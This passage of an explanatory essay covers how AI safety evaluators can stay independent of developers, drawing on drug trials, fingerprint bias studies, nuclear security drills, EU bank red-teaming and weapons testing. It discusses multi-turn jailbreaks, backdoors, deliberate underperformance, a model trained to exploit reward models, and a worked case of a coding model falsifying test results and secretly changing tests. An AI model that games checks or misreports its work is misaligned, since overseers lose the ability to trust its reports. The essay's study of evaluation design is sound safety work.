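| Sponsor | Recruitment, dropouts and results for all patients combined | It could alter the trial to favour its drug, or announce early success |
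| Independent statistician | Results by treatment group | Somebody has to prepare the comparison |
| Monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians | The statistician's report by treatment group | Somebody has to be able to recommend stopping |

The committee normally meets the sponsor's representatives to discuss practical matters such as slow recruitment, then sends them out and studies the results by treatment group. It then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, usually without giving the figures. The sponsor can still infer from a recommendation to continue that the results have probably been neither disastrous nor overwhelmingly good.

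Suppose the sponsor learned halfway through the trial that its heart drug was reducing hospital admissions but not deaths. It could make admissions the main measure of success, and the final analysis would then favour the drug partly because the sponsor had chosen the measure after seeing the results. Honest doctors could also do harm if they heard that the drug was doing better. They might refuse to put patients in the comparison group, and the trial might never show whether the early benefit was real.

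Promising early trial results often disappear as more data come in. In 2015 Orexigen, the maker of the weight-loss drug Contrave, disclosed interim results from a trial of the drug's effect on the heart. Patients on the drug appeared to have 41 percent fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, based on a quarter of the planned data. By the halfway point the difference had shrunk to 12 percent, which could easily have been due to chance. The trial ended early after the disclosure, without establishing the drug's effect on the heart.

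The barrier is limited because the sponsor commonly appoints and pays the committee, whose recommendations are usually advisory. But with the barrier in place, the people with the most to gain cannot use the trial's results to steer it. A promise of good conduct would not prevent that as reliably.

An AI developer that sees safety results halfway through testing could fix only the failures found so far, cut the remaining tests short, or publish only the favourable half. An evaluator could adopt part of the medical arrangement by setting the tests and the pass mark in advance and withholding the running score from the developer until the end. Security teams face a similar temptation when they hear about a simulated attack beforehand.

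### Repairing faults without giving away the test

Evaluators have strong reasons not to keep too much secret from builders. A drug company can't redesign a molecule halfway through a trial, but a software developer can repair a fault the same day, and users may be at risk until it does. Secrecy also makes faulty tests harder to find. The June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42 percent of its problems, and OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified only because engineers could read the tests. An evaluator may also misdiagnose a fault if the builder never sees the evidence.

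Four practices let evaluators pass on what builders need while keeping a test that still works.

Evaluators should report the class of fault before the exact test. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model refuses to explain how to disable a factory's gas alarm, but explains it if the user spreads the request over several messages. She has 100 prompts that succeed this way. She can tell the builder about the weakness, hand over a few examples and keep the rest. The builder then has to fix the general weakness, because it doesn't know which other prompts she will use. Withholding prompts may slow the repair, so if the fault puts people in immediate danger, she should hand over everything and write new tests afterwards.

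If the builder needs more examples, the evaluator can disclose 50 of its 100 attack prompts, chosen at random so that the two halves are comparable, and hold back the rest. If only 5 of the disclosed prompts still work after the repair but 35 of the held-out ones do, the builder has mostly blocked the examples it saw. The held-out set must also be large enough to detect the size of difference that matters. Epoch AI's planned set of 50 problems could have exposed a greatly inflated result for o3 but not a slightly inflated one, because a score of 25 percent on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points.

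Every score the builder receives from the held-out set helps it choose versions that do well on that set. The evaluator can limit this by capping the number of submissions and reporting only a pass or fail. It can also publish how many versions the builder tried, so that readers can allow for luck when a score is, for example, the best of 25.

**Disclosed tests should be retired.** A test the builder has seen is still useful for checking that an old fault has not returned, but it is weak evidence about new ones. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks where they can, and to check before a model starts a task whether it can already recite the details. Epoch AI has released 12 FrontierMath problems as examples and normally reports scores on the private ones.

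Replacing a retired test is expensive. One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make, and evaluators who have to replace such a test every year will need a budget for it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate set of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check, so there are no answers to leak. Safety evaluators could use this approach for some tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in software. It is much harder to apply to a question such as whether a model will deceive its users, because no program can reliably check the answer.

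## How much should an evaluator know, and in what order?

Keeping tests secret limits what the builder learns from the evaluator. But the evaluator also learns from the builder, and what she learns can mislead her even if she has no stake in the result. If a developer's staff tell her they have already checked a model for deception and found none, she may read an ambiguous answer as innocent. If they tell her nothing, she may not know where to look. Forensic scientists have argued about this problem for decades, because a fingerprint examiner can easily learn whom the police suspect.

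### Fingerprint examiners who knew too much

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Several other experts agreed with the match, and the authorities arrested him.

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes a test of five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed months earlier to be tested at an unannounced time. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched, and asked for an opinion based on the prints alone. Each pair actually came from one of the expert's own old cases, and the expert had judged it a clear match about five years before. Two other experts, who had not been told the FBI story, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

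Only one of the five experts stood by the original decision. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Five people is a very small sample, and Curley, Munro and colleagues point out in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that the experiment had no control group. The experts might have changed their minds even without the misleading story. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners, with no misleading story, on prints they had judged seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89 percent of their matches, and most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". If each of Dror's experts had an 11 percent chance of abandoning a match, the chance that at least four of the five would do so is less than one in a thousand.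 The two studies used different prints and different intervals, so the comparison is rough, but ordinary inconsistency seems unlikely to explain Dror's result.

The size of the effect under normal conditions is much less certain. Dror and Charlton ran a second experiment with more ordinary information, such as a suspect's confession or alibi. Six examiners each looked again at eight pairs from their old cases, four with such information and four without. They changed their decisions on 4 of the 24 pairs shown with the information and 2 of the 24 shown without it. Chance could easily produce a gap of two decisions. Five of the six changes were on pairs the examiners had originally rated as difficult. Later papers, including *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite the 4 in 24 as 17 percent without mentioning the 2 in 24.

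A 2019 review by Cooper and Meterko covered 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines, according to a summary published by CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics. Knowing a previous decision influenced examiners in all four studies that looked at it. The reviewers work for the Innocence Project, which tries to free wrongly convicted people and so has an interest in exposing unreliable evidence. They acknowledged that many of the studies were small and that some used statistics incorrectly.

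Some experiments found no such effect. Curley and colleagues cite one in which background information made no difference to comparisons of shoe prints. In another, by Searston and colleagues, knowing that a crime was serious made people more willing to declare a match but left their overall accuracy unchanged. But a person's accuracy can stay the same while they miss fewer real matches and declare more false ones, and that change would matter a great deal to a court or to anyone relying on a safety evaluation.

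The studies of previous decisions are probably the most relevant to safety evaluators. The story about Madrid gave the experts an authoritative answer before they looked at the prints. A developer does much the same when it opens a briefing with its own test results.

### Linear sequential unmasking

A fingerprint examiner doesn't need to know whether a suspect confessed, but she does need to see the suspect's print. *Biased and Biasing* explains that the print can bias her too, because she may start to find its features in a blurred print from the crime scene. Investigators concluded that this kind of circular reasoning contributed to the Mayfield error.

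Linear sequential unmasking deals with the problem by controlling the order in which the examiner receives information. It works as follows:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its distinctive features.
2. She then receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. She may revise her original analysis only within set limits, and must document every change.

The procedure does not keep out information that the examiner never needs. To keep it from her, a laboratory can appoint a case manager, who reads the whole file, talks to the police and decides which tests the case requires. The examiner sees only what the case manager passes on. If she needs to know what surface the print came from, for example, the case manager can tell her without mentioning a confession in the same file.

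An expanded version of the procedure covers other kinds of evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, it begins with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant evidence. A forensic pathologist would therefore examine a body before reading a witness's account of the death.

A related technique is the evidence line-up, in which the examiner compares the crime-scene sample with samples from several people. In a 1987 experiment by Larry Miller, none of the suspects' hairs came from the same person as the crime-scene hair. Trained examiners declared a match in 30.4 percent of tests with one suspect's hair, compared with 3.8 percent of tests with five. Presenting only one suspect's hair seems to have suggested to examiners that it was the match.

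### An evaluator who knows too little

Some forensic scientists think ignorance is the greater danger. Curley and colleagues report Rudin and Inman's argument that an examiner who does not know the circumstances of a case may answer the wrong question or run worthless tests. Background information can also be good evidence. If most suspects who confess left the print, an examiner who leans towards a match after hearing of a confession will often be right.

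The legal scholar William Thompson has a strong reply to this second argument in what he calls the criminalist's paradox. An examiner may become more accurate by considering a confession, yet make the court less accurate. The jury hears about both the confession and the fingerprint match and treats them as separate pieces of evidence, even though the confession helped produce the match.

Safety evaluations can create the same double counting. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is as likely to be dishonest as honest. The developer tests it and finds nothing wrong, a result four times as likely if the model is honest as if it is dishonest. An outside evaluator then reports an equally strong result. If the two results are independent, the odds that the model is honest rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. If the evaluator simply followed the developer's opinion, her report adds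 nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The regulator cannot tell which figure to use unless it knows what the evaluator had seen when she formed her view.

Thompson's reply does not help an evaluator who lacks the facts needed to design a sensible test. If an AI model fails to answer a question about making a toxin, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be following an instruction to refuse. If it behaves honestly throughout a test, it may be honest in general, or it may have detected the test. An evaluator who can't distinguish these possibilities may give a confident but wrong answer, however impartial she is.

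### Levels of access to an AI model

AI researchers classify an evaluator's access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, she can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with the reasoning it writes before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets her read and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. She can also retrain the model towards a goal she chooses.

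A good black-box test observes what a model does and need not rely on what the model says about itself. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, therefore understate the value of black-box testing when they compare it to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". But no evaluator can try every possible request. A model with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, may pass every test that omits the trigger.

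Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed scheme in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They consider access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, then combine them into three levels. They wrote partly to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

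| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Errors it helps to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusal training, written reasoning, and the ability to switch safety filters off | The model's standing instructions and tools, an outline of its training data, brief statements about internal tests, and details of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Missing obvious dangers; mistaking a refusal for inability |
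| AL2 | Adds grey-box access: further training on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds detailed methods for internal tests and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 working days | Missing abilities that ordinary requests do not bring out; imprecise estimates from small samples |
| AL3 | Adds white-box access: activations, training signals and direct inspection of the filters | Adds full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 working days | Missing backdoors or deliberate underperformance; accepting a flawed internal test |

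Most of the errors in the table are false negatives, in which an evaluator misses a real danger. Access can also reduce false positives, in which she reports a danger that doesn't exist. Charnock and colleagues attribute this reduction mainly to more time and context, since an evaluator who can repeat a surprising test may discover that her own software caused the result.

The levels are based on published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody has measured how many errors each level prevents. The evidence for white-box methods comes mainly from models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed commercial model.

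Deeper access creates risks for the developer. An evaluator who can see the model's word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and her notes on how to defeat its safeguards would be valuable to a criminal. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator can open. They consider AL2 already practical.

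More of one kind of access does not always make up for less of another. A complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor that an evaluator could find by examining the model's activations. Full internal reports are of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read them.

### Anthropic's blind auditing exercise

The best-known test of whether deeper access helps comes from Anthropic. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a goal it would not readily admit to. The goal was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting flaws in their scoring. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal.

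Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its answers, and did not discover the goal.

The result favours deeper access, but only one team went without it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other three teams had both the weights and the training data, so comparing the teams cannot show which kind of access mattered more. The organisers had instilled the goal partly through documents that described the scoring flaws, which gave anyone searching the training data something definite to find. A goal that emerged by accident might leave no such documents. Because every team investigated a model with a planted goal, the exercise cannot show how often they would have raised a false alarm about an ordinary model.

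The successful teams in the exercise could examine almost everything except the answer they were looking for, which shows that an evaluator can have deep access to a model without knowing what its builders believe about it.

### Staged access for one safety claim

An evaluator can examine a model's weights, activations and behaviour from the start, just as a fingerprint examiner can examine the print from a crime scene. The developer's test results and explanations are more like the police's theory of the case, and she should record her own finding before she sees them. She does need them eventually, because the developer may know about a fault in her method or a weakness she has overlooked.

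Suppose a developer sells a model that writes and tests software, and claims that "this model does not falsify its test results". An outside team of three has 20 working days to check the claim. One member, the case manager, deals with the developer, and the other two do the testing.

**Predictions (days 1 and 2).** The case manager finds out what tools the model uses and what work customers give it. She tells the testers this but withholds the developer's evidence for its claim. The testers define falsification as reporting that a test passed when it failed or never ran, or secretly changing a test so that it passes. They predict that the model will do this in about 1 percent of tasks it can't complete, and more often when the user mentions a deadline. They also agree that any confirmed case will count against the claim as worded.

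Blind testing runs from day 3 to day 11. The testers give the model 300 tasks, each with at least one test that no honest solution can pass. A separate computer, which the model cannot alter, records what happened in every test. The testers may read the model's reasoning and activations. The case manager also mixes in unlabelled reports from two other models, one trained to falsify results and one with a good record, to check that the testers can tell them apart. The testers find that the model under evaluation gave a false report in 6 of the 300 tasks, or 2 percent.

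On day 12, the team writes down this result, its margin of error (roughly 0.7 to 4.3 percent) and the kinds of work it did not test. The case manager dates the document and deposits a copy where neither the developer nor the team can change it.

**Opening the records (days 13 to 17).** The team now asks for everything else and starts with the material that contains the least interpretation, reading the training records first, then the developer's own test results, and interviewing staff last. The training records show that the developer rewarded the model for summarising other AI agents' work without checking the summaries against what the agents had done. The developer had found no false reports in 2,000 tasks, but the model could pass every test in those tasks, so it had little reason to lie. In an interview, an engineer notices that the team's recording computer sometimes misread a slow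 test as a failed one.

**Revision (days 18 to 20).** The team checks the engineer's point, runs 100 new tasks in which the model summarises other agents' work, and logs each change to its finding.

| Sealed finding | Revised finding | Source of the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 false reports in 300 tasks | 3 in 300 | Interview with an engineer | A recording fault; a check of all 300 tasks cleared four reports and exposed one that the team had missed |
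| No tests of summaries of other agents' work | 9 false reports in 100 tasks | Training records | The developer had rewarded these summaries without checking them |
| No view on the developer's own test | The test gives little support to the claim | Internal test results | The model could pass every test in the 2,000 tasks |

The team was right to check all 300 tasks. If it had checked just the six that embarrassed the developer, the correction could only have helped the developer. The log lets a reader notice this kind of one-sided review. A reader can also see that the team found false reports before it spoke to anyone at the company, and that talking to the company then helped the team find a worse problem.

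The final 100 tasks are weaker evidence in one respect, because the testers knew by then where to expect trouble. The effect should be small here, since a computer compares each summary with the record and the result depends little on the testers' judgement. To test a claim such as "this model does not manipulate its users", people would have to interpret conversations, so the team should then bring in new testers for the last stage.

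### The limits of staged access

The case for giving AI evaluators information in stages draws on forensic science, where there is stronger evidence that information biases experts than that staging it helps. Dror's experiments show that information can sway experts, but they did not test whether revealing it in stages makes experts more accurate.

Staging also takes time and people. The example uses six of its 20 days to record predictions, seal the finding and revise it, and one person in three to manage information. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* (2019) describes such measures as "resource hungry" and advises laboratories to weigh the resources they need against the risk. For an evaluator with only a week, a reasonable minimum is to write down a dated finding before reading the developer's results. This takes about an hour and preserves the most important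 part of the record. Full staging makes most sense when the judgement is subjective and the decision is very important, such as whether to release a much more capable model.

The model may also change during a long evaluation. Charnock and colleagues note that the version an evaluator receives 20 working days before release may differ from the one customers get. A sealed finding should therefore identify the exact version tested, and the evaluator should repeat some of the tests on the final version.

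Staging does not make a developer open its records. The company in the example could have withheld its training data, or released it on day 19, and the team would never have tested the summaries. A case manager can log every request, with the date and the reply, so that readers at least learn what was missing. She can also ask for a random sample of records, which makes it harder for the developer to choose flattering ones. But a developer that controls its own files can still leave things out, and an evaluator may not know enough to ask for them.

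The sealed finding can itself bias the evaluator, who may defend her first result against good evidence that it is wrong. Agents in Moore and colleagues' negotiation experiments may similarly have stuck to positions they had already taken. Sealing the finding without publishing it may make it less embarrassing to change. Having someone outside the original team judge disputed changes may also help.

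The hardest limit to overcome is that an evaluator who has read the developer's explanation of a fault will remember it when she tests the next model, so the procedure works best the first time she uses it. An evaluator who works in the developer's offices may hear the explanation over lunch before she has tested anything. Her organisation could keep some testers off site and send them only the model and the technical facts they need, while colleagues on site study the records and talk to staff. A small organisation may not have enough people to maintain this internal information barrier.

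## Should the people who attack a system be separate from those who build it?

An attacker should be independent of the builder for the same reasons as any other evaluator, and also because a failed attack is unusually hard to interpret. People who build a defence tend to test the failures they foresaw. Suppose a museum's security manager puts cameras on the three doors she thinks a thief would use. If she then plans a mock burglary, she will probably send the burglar through one of those doors, because she would already have put a camera on any other way in she had thought of.

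She also gains if the burglary fails, since if it succeeded she would have to tell the museum's director that her cameras do not work. She might therefore pick a quiet night, stop the exercise early or count a doubtful result as a capture. An inspector who finds a fault can show it to the director, but a failed burglary leaves the director with little evidence of whether the cameras are good or the burglar didn't try hard.

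In physical security, the builder is usually the plant operator or guard company that designs and runs the defence. An outside attacker has no reason to protect the builder's reputation, but may still share some of its blind spots.

### The Y-12 exercise

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards faced four mock attacks, in an exercise meant to provide realistic data for the site's security plan. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four. They won all four, which made the site's federal manager suspicious.

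The US Energy Department's inspector general reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two of the guards who took part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. But the order of the attacks was secret, and someone who had seen the simulations could tell from certain events which attack was under way. The inspector general called the results tainted and said nobody should rely on them.

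The guards' employer, Wackenhut Services, also helped to plan the exercises in detail. Part of its pay depended on how the government judged its performance. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that the company received $2.2 million in award fees and an "outstanding" rating for the period through July 2003. Wackenhut therefore had a financial reason to want good results from a test it was helping to write. The inspector general asked the department to consider whether one contractor should both provide the guards and plan the exercises, and recommended stronger barriers to keep advance information from the guards.

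Investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several also described a pattern of earlier cases going back to the mid-1980s. They said, for example, that managers had told guards which building the attackers would target, or had replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones. The investigators found these witnesses credible but could find no documents to support or refute their accounts. The two employees the witnesses had named denied the allegations.

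The evidence for the 2003 leak is much stronger. The leak came to light largely because simulations run before the exercise had predicted a worse result for the defenders. Without that prediction, their four victories might have looked like good security.

### Mock attackers at nuclear power plants

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also tests the guards at commercial reactors with mock attacks. From 1991 to 2001 it chose the targets and the industry supplied the attackers, who could include guards from the plant under test, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). But Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear security, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the NRC provided the attackers itself. He also reports that 27 of the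 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the attackers, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand.

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC wanted more skilled mock attackers. The industry preferred to keep the existing arrangements, and worried that a single permanent team would become better than the attackers that plants were required to repel. The NRC still decided that the industry should train a national pool. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, gave the contract to the Wackenhut Corporation, the parent of Y-12's guard company. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants.

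Critics immediately objected to this relationship. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Wells (2004) told Congress on behalf of its audit office, GAO, that it "raises questions about the force's independence" and could compromise the exercises. POGO, a watchdog group, called it a "blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut's attackers might go easy on its guards, and an NRC official also wondered whether the attackers would be more aggressive at plants guarded by competitors.

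In reply, the industry promised that the head of the attack team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive and no longer to the manager in charge of the guards. It also promised that the team would recruit from all nuclear sites, including those guarded by other companies, and that nobody would attack their home plant. Wackenhut argued that there was no real conflict, because the NRC controlled and judged the exercises, and that any security firm with the contract would have faced the same suspicion.

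The NRC Office of the Inspector General found these steps reasonable but said they could not guarantee complete separation. The commitments were voluntary, and the NRC could not enforce them. The trade body could check two of them against the team's roster, but said it had to rely on the chief executive's assurance about the reporting line. In March 2006 the head of the attack team moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut. The evidence that this clear conflict of interest had changed any result was weak, and investigators who watched exercises at three plants saw no sign that the guards knew the plans.

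Information could also leak without help from Wackenhut. GAO reported in 2006 that the plans were poorly protected at two of the three inspections it observed. At one, a plant employee on a safety walk made gestures that may have shown guards the evening's targets. At the other, guards could see the attackers getting into position. Some of this risk comes from making an exercise safe, since a real attack would not involve a safety walk.

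GAO also criticised how the NRC had decided the strength of the attack. NRC staff had asked for the industry's views on a draft while they were still assessing the intelligence, then made changes the industry recommended although the intelligence had not changed. GAO advised the NRC to have a different office deal with the industry. The NRC replied that it had combined the two steps to save time after September 2001, and had since gone back to consulting the industry after assessing the intelligence. Who decides the strength of the attack matters as much as who employs the attackers, because the public learns little from even a wholly independent attack team if the builder has helped to decide how strong that team may be.

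Congress changed the law in 2005. The U.S. Code (2014) now requires mock attacks at least every three years and requires the NRC to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results, as far as the NRC judges necessary. It does not prohibit a guard company from supplying the attackers.

The NRC later provided the mock attackers itself, but it now plans to stop. According to Safford, the Commission decided in April 2026 that after the current three-year cycle it would observe a single exercise run by the plant's operator instead of running its own. It has observed operators' exercises since 2014, but it has also run its own. Until then, operators will have a larger part in writing the scenarios, and the NRC will describe the results in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026)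 says that under its wider reform, security inspections will need about half the resources they did before, and that the NRC will still review and approve the scenarios.

Lyman considers the change legally dubious and points out that the NRC's own staff had not proposed it. The staff had recommended two exercises per inspection, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Lyman thinks operators will have too many chances to tilt an exercise in their favour. An observer can see whether guards follow the rules, but not as easily whether the operator chose an easy attack. How well the exercises test security will therefore depend largely on whether the NRC keeps a real veto over scenarios once operators run them.

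### European tests of banks

The most developed rules for separating attackers from defenders come from European finance. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for tests in which hired attackers use real criminals' methods against a bank's working systems. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo similar tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

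A selected firm must normally hold a test at least every three years, with at least 12 weeks of active attack, according to DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial guide. The rules divide the work among several groups:

- The control team is a small group of the firm's own staff who know about the test. They manage it, deal with the authority and keep it secret from their colleagues.
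- At least two test managers at the authority oversee the test.
- An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and drafts realistic scenarios.
- The red team carries out the attack.
- The blue team, the staff who defend the firm's systems, know nothing about the test until the active phase ends.

The test measures how defenders respond to an attack they don't expect, because criminals don't usually give notice. If a bank's security staff knew that an attack was coming in March, they would watch their screens more closely, cancel leave and put off risky changes to the system. The control team still has to know, because the attack runs on systems that hold customers' money and someone must be able to stop it.

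DORA allows some firms to use their own employees as attackers if the authority approves and checks that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. These firms must still use an outside intelligence company, and must hire outside attackers for every third test. Banks that the EU classes as significant, mostly large ones under the European Central Bank's direct supervision, must always use outside attackers. The original TIBER-EU framework required outside attackers for every test, so DORA relaxed the rule for smaller firms.

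Using threat intelligence from outside the firm is a sensible safeguard when the attackers are employees. Employees may share their colleagues' assumptions about where an attack will come from, so it helps to have someone else draft the scenarios. This does less to counter the incentive to go easy on the firm, because employees can still try less hard than outsiders would. Requiring outside attackers for every third test gives the authority a check on this. If outsiders quickly succeed where employees have failed twice, the authority has reason to doubt the earlier results.

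The separation ends after the active phase. The attackers must deliver their report within four weeks. Within ten weeks, the defenders write their own report and the two sides review the attack together, which is called purple teaming. The attackers explain each step, and the defenders compare it with their records to see what they missed and why. TIBER-EU originally encouraged this joint work, and DORA made it compulsory.

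When everything is complete, the authority confirms in writing that the test followed the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept it. This confirmation does not certify that the bank is secure. Firms have good reasons to keep the detailed findings confidential, but outsiders therefore cannot yet judge whether the DORA tests find more faults than tests with less separation.

### Independent testing of American weapons

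American law has stricter rules about who may take part in weapons testing but puts less emphasis on surprise. Before a major weapon can go into full production, the armed forces must complete an operational test, in which ordinary military users try it under realistic combat conditions. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code bars employees of the weapon's contractor from helping to run this test. A contractor that helped to develop the weapon also may not help to set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance.

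The law makes an exception for work that the contractor's staff would do in war, because keeping them away would make the test less realistic. If a company's mechanics will maintain an aircraft at a combat base, they may also maintain it during the test, but they are not allowed to decide what counts as a successful flight.

Contractors take a large part in earlier, developmental tests, which are meant to find and repair faults, so a weapon goes through joint work before it is judged independently. Tests of European banks reverse the order, with an independent attack followed by a joint review. Both systems keep the builder out of the judgement that other people will rely on.

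### What attackers lose by keeping their distance

There are good arguments for letting attackers and builders work together. Suppose an outside team has 12 weeks to attack a bank and takes five of them to work out how its payment system fits together, which one of the bank's engineers could have explained in an afternoon. A real criminal group might study the bank for a year, so a short test by attackers who start out knowing little about its systems can be weaker than the threat it is meant to represent.

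The European rules partly deal with this by allowing a "leg-up". If the attackers cannot get further and have no reasonable alternative, the control team may give them information or access. The bank then learns what would happen if a criminal got past that point, provided the report records where the attackers needed help.

Attackers who are stopped early can't find faults in the deeper defences. GAO noticed this problem at nuclear plants, where exercises ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so stopping it at the outer fence left the inner defences untested. The industry's trade body suggested letting the attackers go on to challenge each layer. It is a biased source on who should run the exercises because it has an interest in passing them, but here it was asking for a harder test.

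Joint work can also speed repairs, because an attacker who works beside a builder can test each repair before the builder moves on to something else. The NRC's staff originally favoured attackers from the industry partly because they would return to their own plants after two or three years and train the guards there.

An evaluator who knows too little may depend on the people she is testing. After intruders reached Y-12's uranium store in July 2012, federal inspectors prepared a written test of the guards' knowledge. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that the inspectors had sent the test to the company running the site so that the company could check its accuracy. The company passed it to the guard contractor, whose managers distributed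 it widely, with the answers.

The inspectors said they had consulted the contractors because federal officials at such sites often lacked the detailed knowledge to review a test. The guard contractor's staff denied any intention to cheat, but the inspector general found their denial hard to believe. The agency responsible for Y-12 blamed a contractor official for abusing a position of trust, and did not accept that weak federal oversight had contributed. Both explanations could be right, because the official should have protected the test and better-informed federal staff would not have needed to send it to him.

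### What each arrangement can certify

These arguments concern different uses of an attack. A builder who wants to fix as many faults as possible before a deadline has good reason to work closely with the attacker. Someone deciding whether to trust the finished system needs to know how well it withstands attacks by people who did not help design it.

| Arrangement | What it can certify | What it cannot certify |
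|---|---|---|
| Full separation: attackers and builders never work together | Whether attackers with a stated amount of time, skill and knowledge could defeat the system | The cause of a failure that the attackers did not understand, or the absence of deeper faults |
| Separation until the attackers record their findings, then joint review | The same, plus the likely cause of each fault and, after a new test, whether the repair works | The absence of faults that neither side has thought of |
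| Joint work throughout | That the team found and repaired the faults on its list | How the system would stand up to an attacker who had not worked with the builder |

For a system that other people must rely on, it is usually best to keep attackers and builders separate until the findings are on record. This requires only slightly more resources than full separation, and the builder learns much more. But at least some of the people who test the repairs should be new, since the first attackers will have heard the builder's explanations.

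A few attempts give little certainty, whether or not the attackers are separate from the builders. Suppose a guard force would repel 60 percent of attacks, and the results are independent. It has a 60 percent chance of winning one exercise and a 13 percent chance of winning four in a row (0.6⁴). A single clean result is therefore weak evidence, even when the attackers are honest and skilled. A list of what they tried and how far they got is more informative than the final score.

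### Red teams inside and outside AI companies

An AI developer's internal red team normally works with the builders. The developer decides which safeguards to attack, how long the work can take and what result would delay a release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes red teaming as a way to stress-test particular safeguards and supply data for new evaluations. Internal red teaming helps the builders fix faults, and the team's knowledge of the system should help it find them quickly. But it cannot show how the model would fare against attackers with different ideas and no stake in the release date.

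OpenAI says the independent evaluations it commissions are open-ended and that outside teams use their own methods. It has given some of these teams early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, and selected results from its own tests. It would be better to withhold those results until the teams have recorded their own findings.

A government body can have considerable control over its own tests. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute examined whether models could break into simulated computer networks. The institute set the target and the measure of success, and named the systems that were off limits. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

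| Decision | Internal red team | Outside testers invited by an AI developer | Test of a significant bank under DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | The developer chooses | The testers choose, within a scope agreed with the developer | An outside company drafts scenarios, the bank selects from them and the authority approves the plan |
| Time | The developer decides | The developer's grant of access sets the limit | At least 12 weeks of active attack |
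| Success criteria | The developer decides | The testers define success in their own tests, but the developer decides what result would stop a release | The test plan sets the attackers' objectives, and the authority approves it |

Outside testers of AI models are freer to choose their methods than the time and scope rows might suggest. But if they disagree with the developer about what to attack or when to stop, no authority can settle it. For example, OpenAI's account of external testing gives no minimum length for a test, so a team could be free to choose its methods but have too few days to use them.

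OpenAI sometimes attacks its own models instead of using outsiders. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it tested whether a criminal could retrain them to become dangerously capable in biology or computer security. OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outside experts to review its methods and results over several weeks. It argued that few organisations outside the largest AI companies have the equipment and expertise for such large experiments, so outsiders would probably have learned less by repeating them than by reviewing them. OpenAI changed its method on the reviewers' advice and published which recommendations it had followed and why it had rejected others.

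This is a reasonable use of scarce expertise, but it resembles the NRC's plan to watch exercises that the operators run. The reviewers could certify that the method was sound and that the evidence supported OpenAI's conclusion, but not that an independent attacker had tried and failed, because OpenAI chose the attack and defined the level of ability that would count as dangerous. A developer could partly address this by lending outsiders its computers and engineers and letting the outsiders direct some of the experiments.

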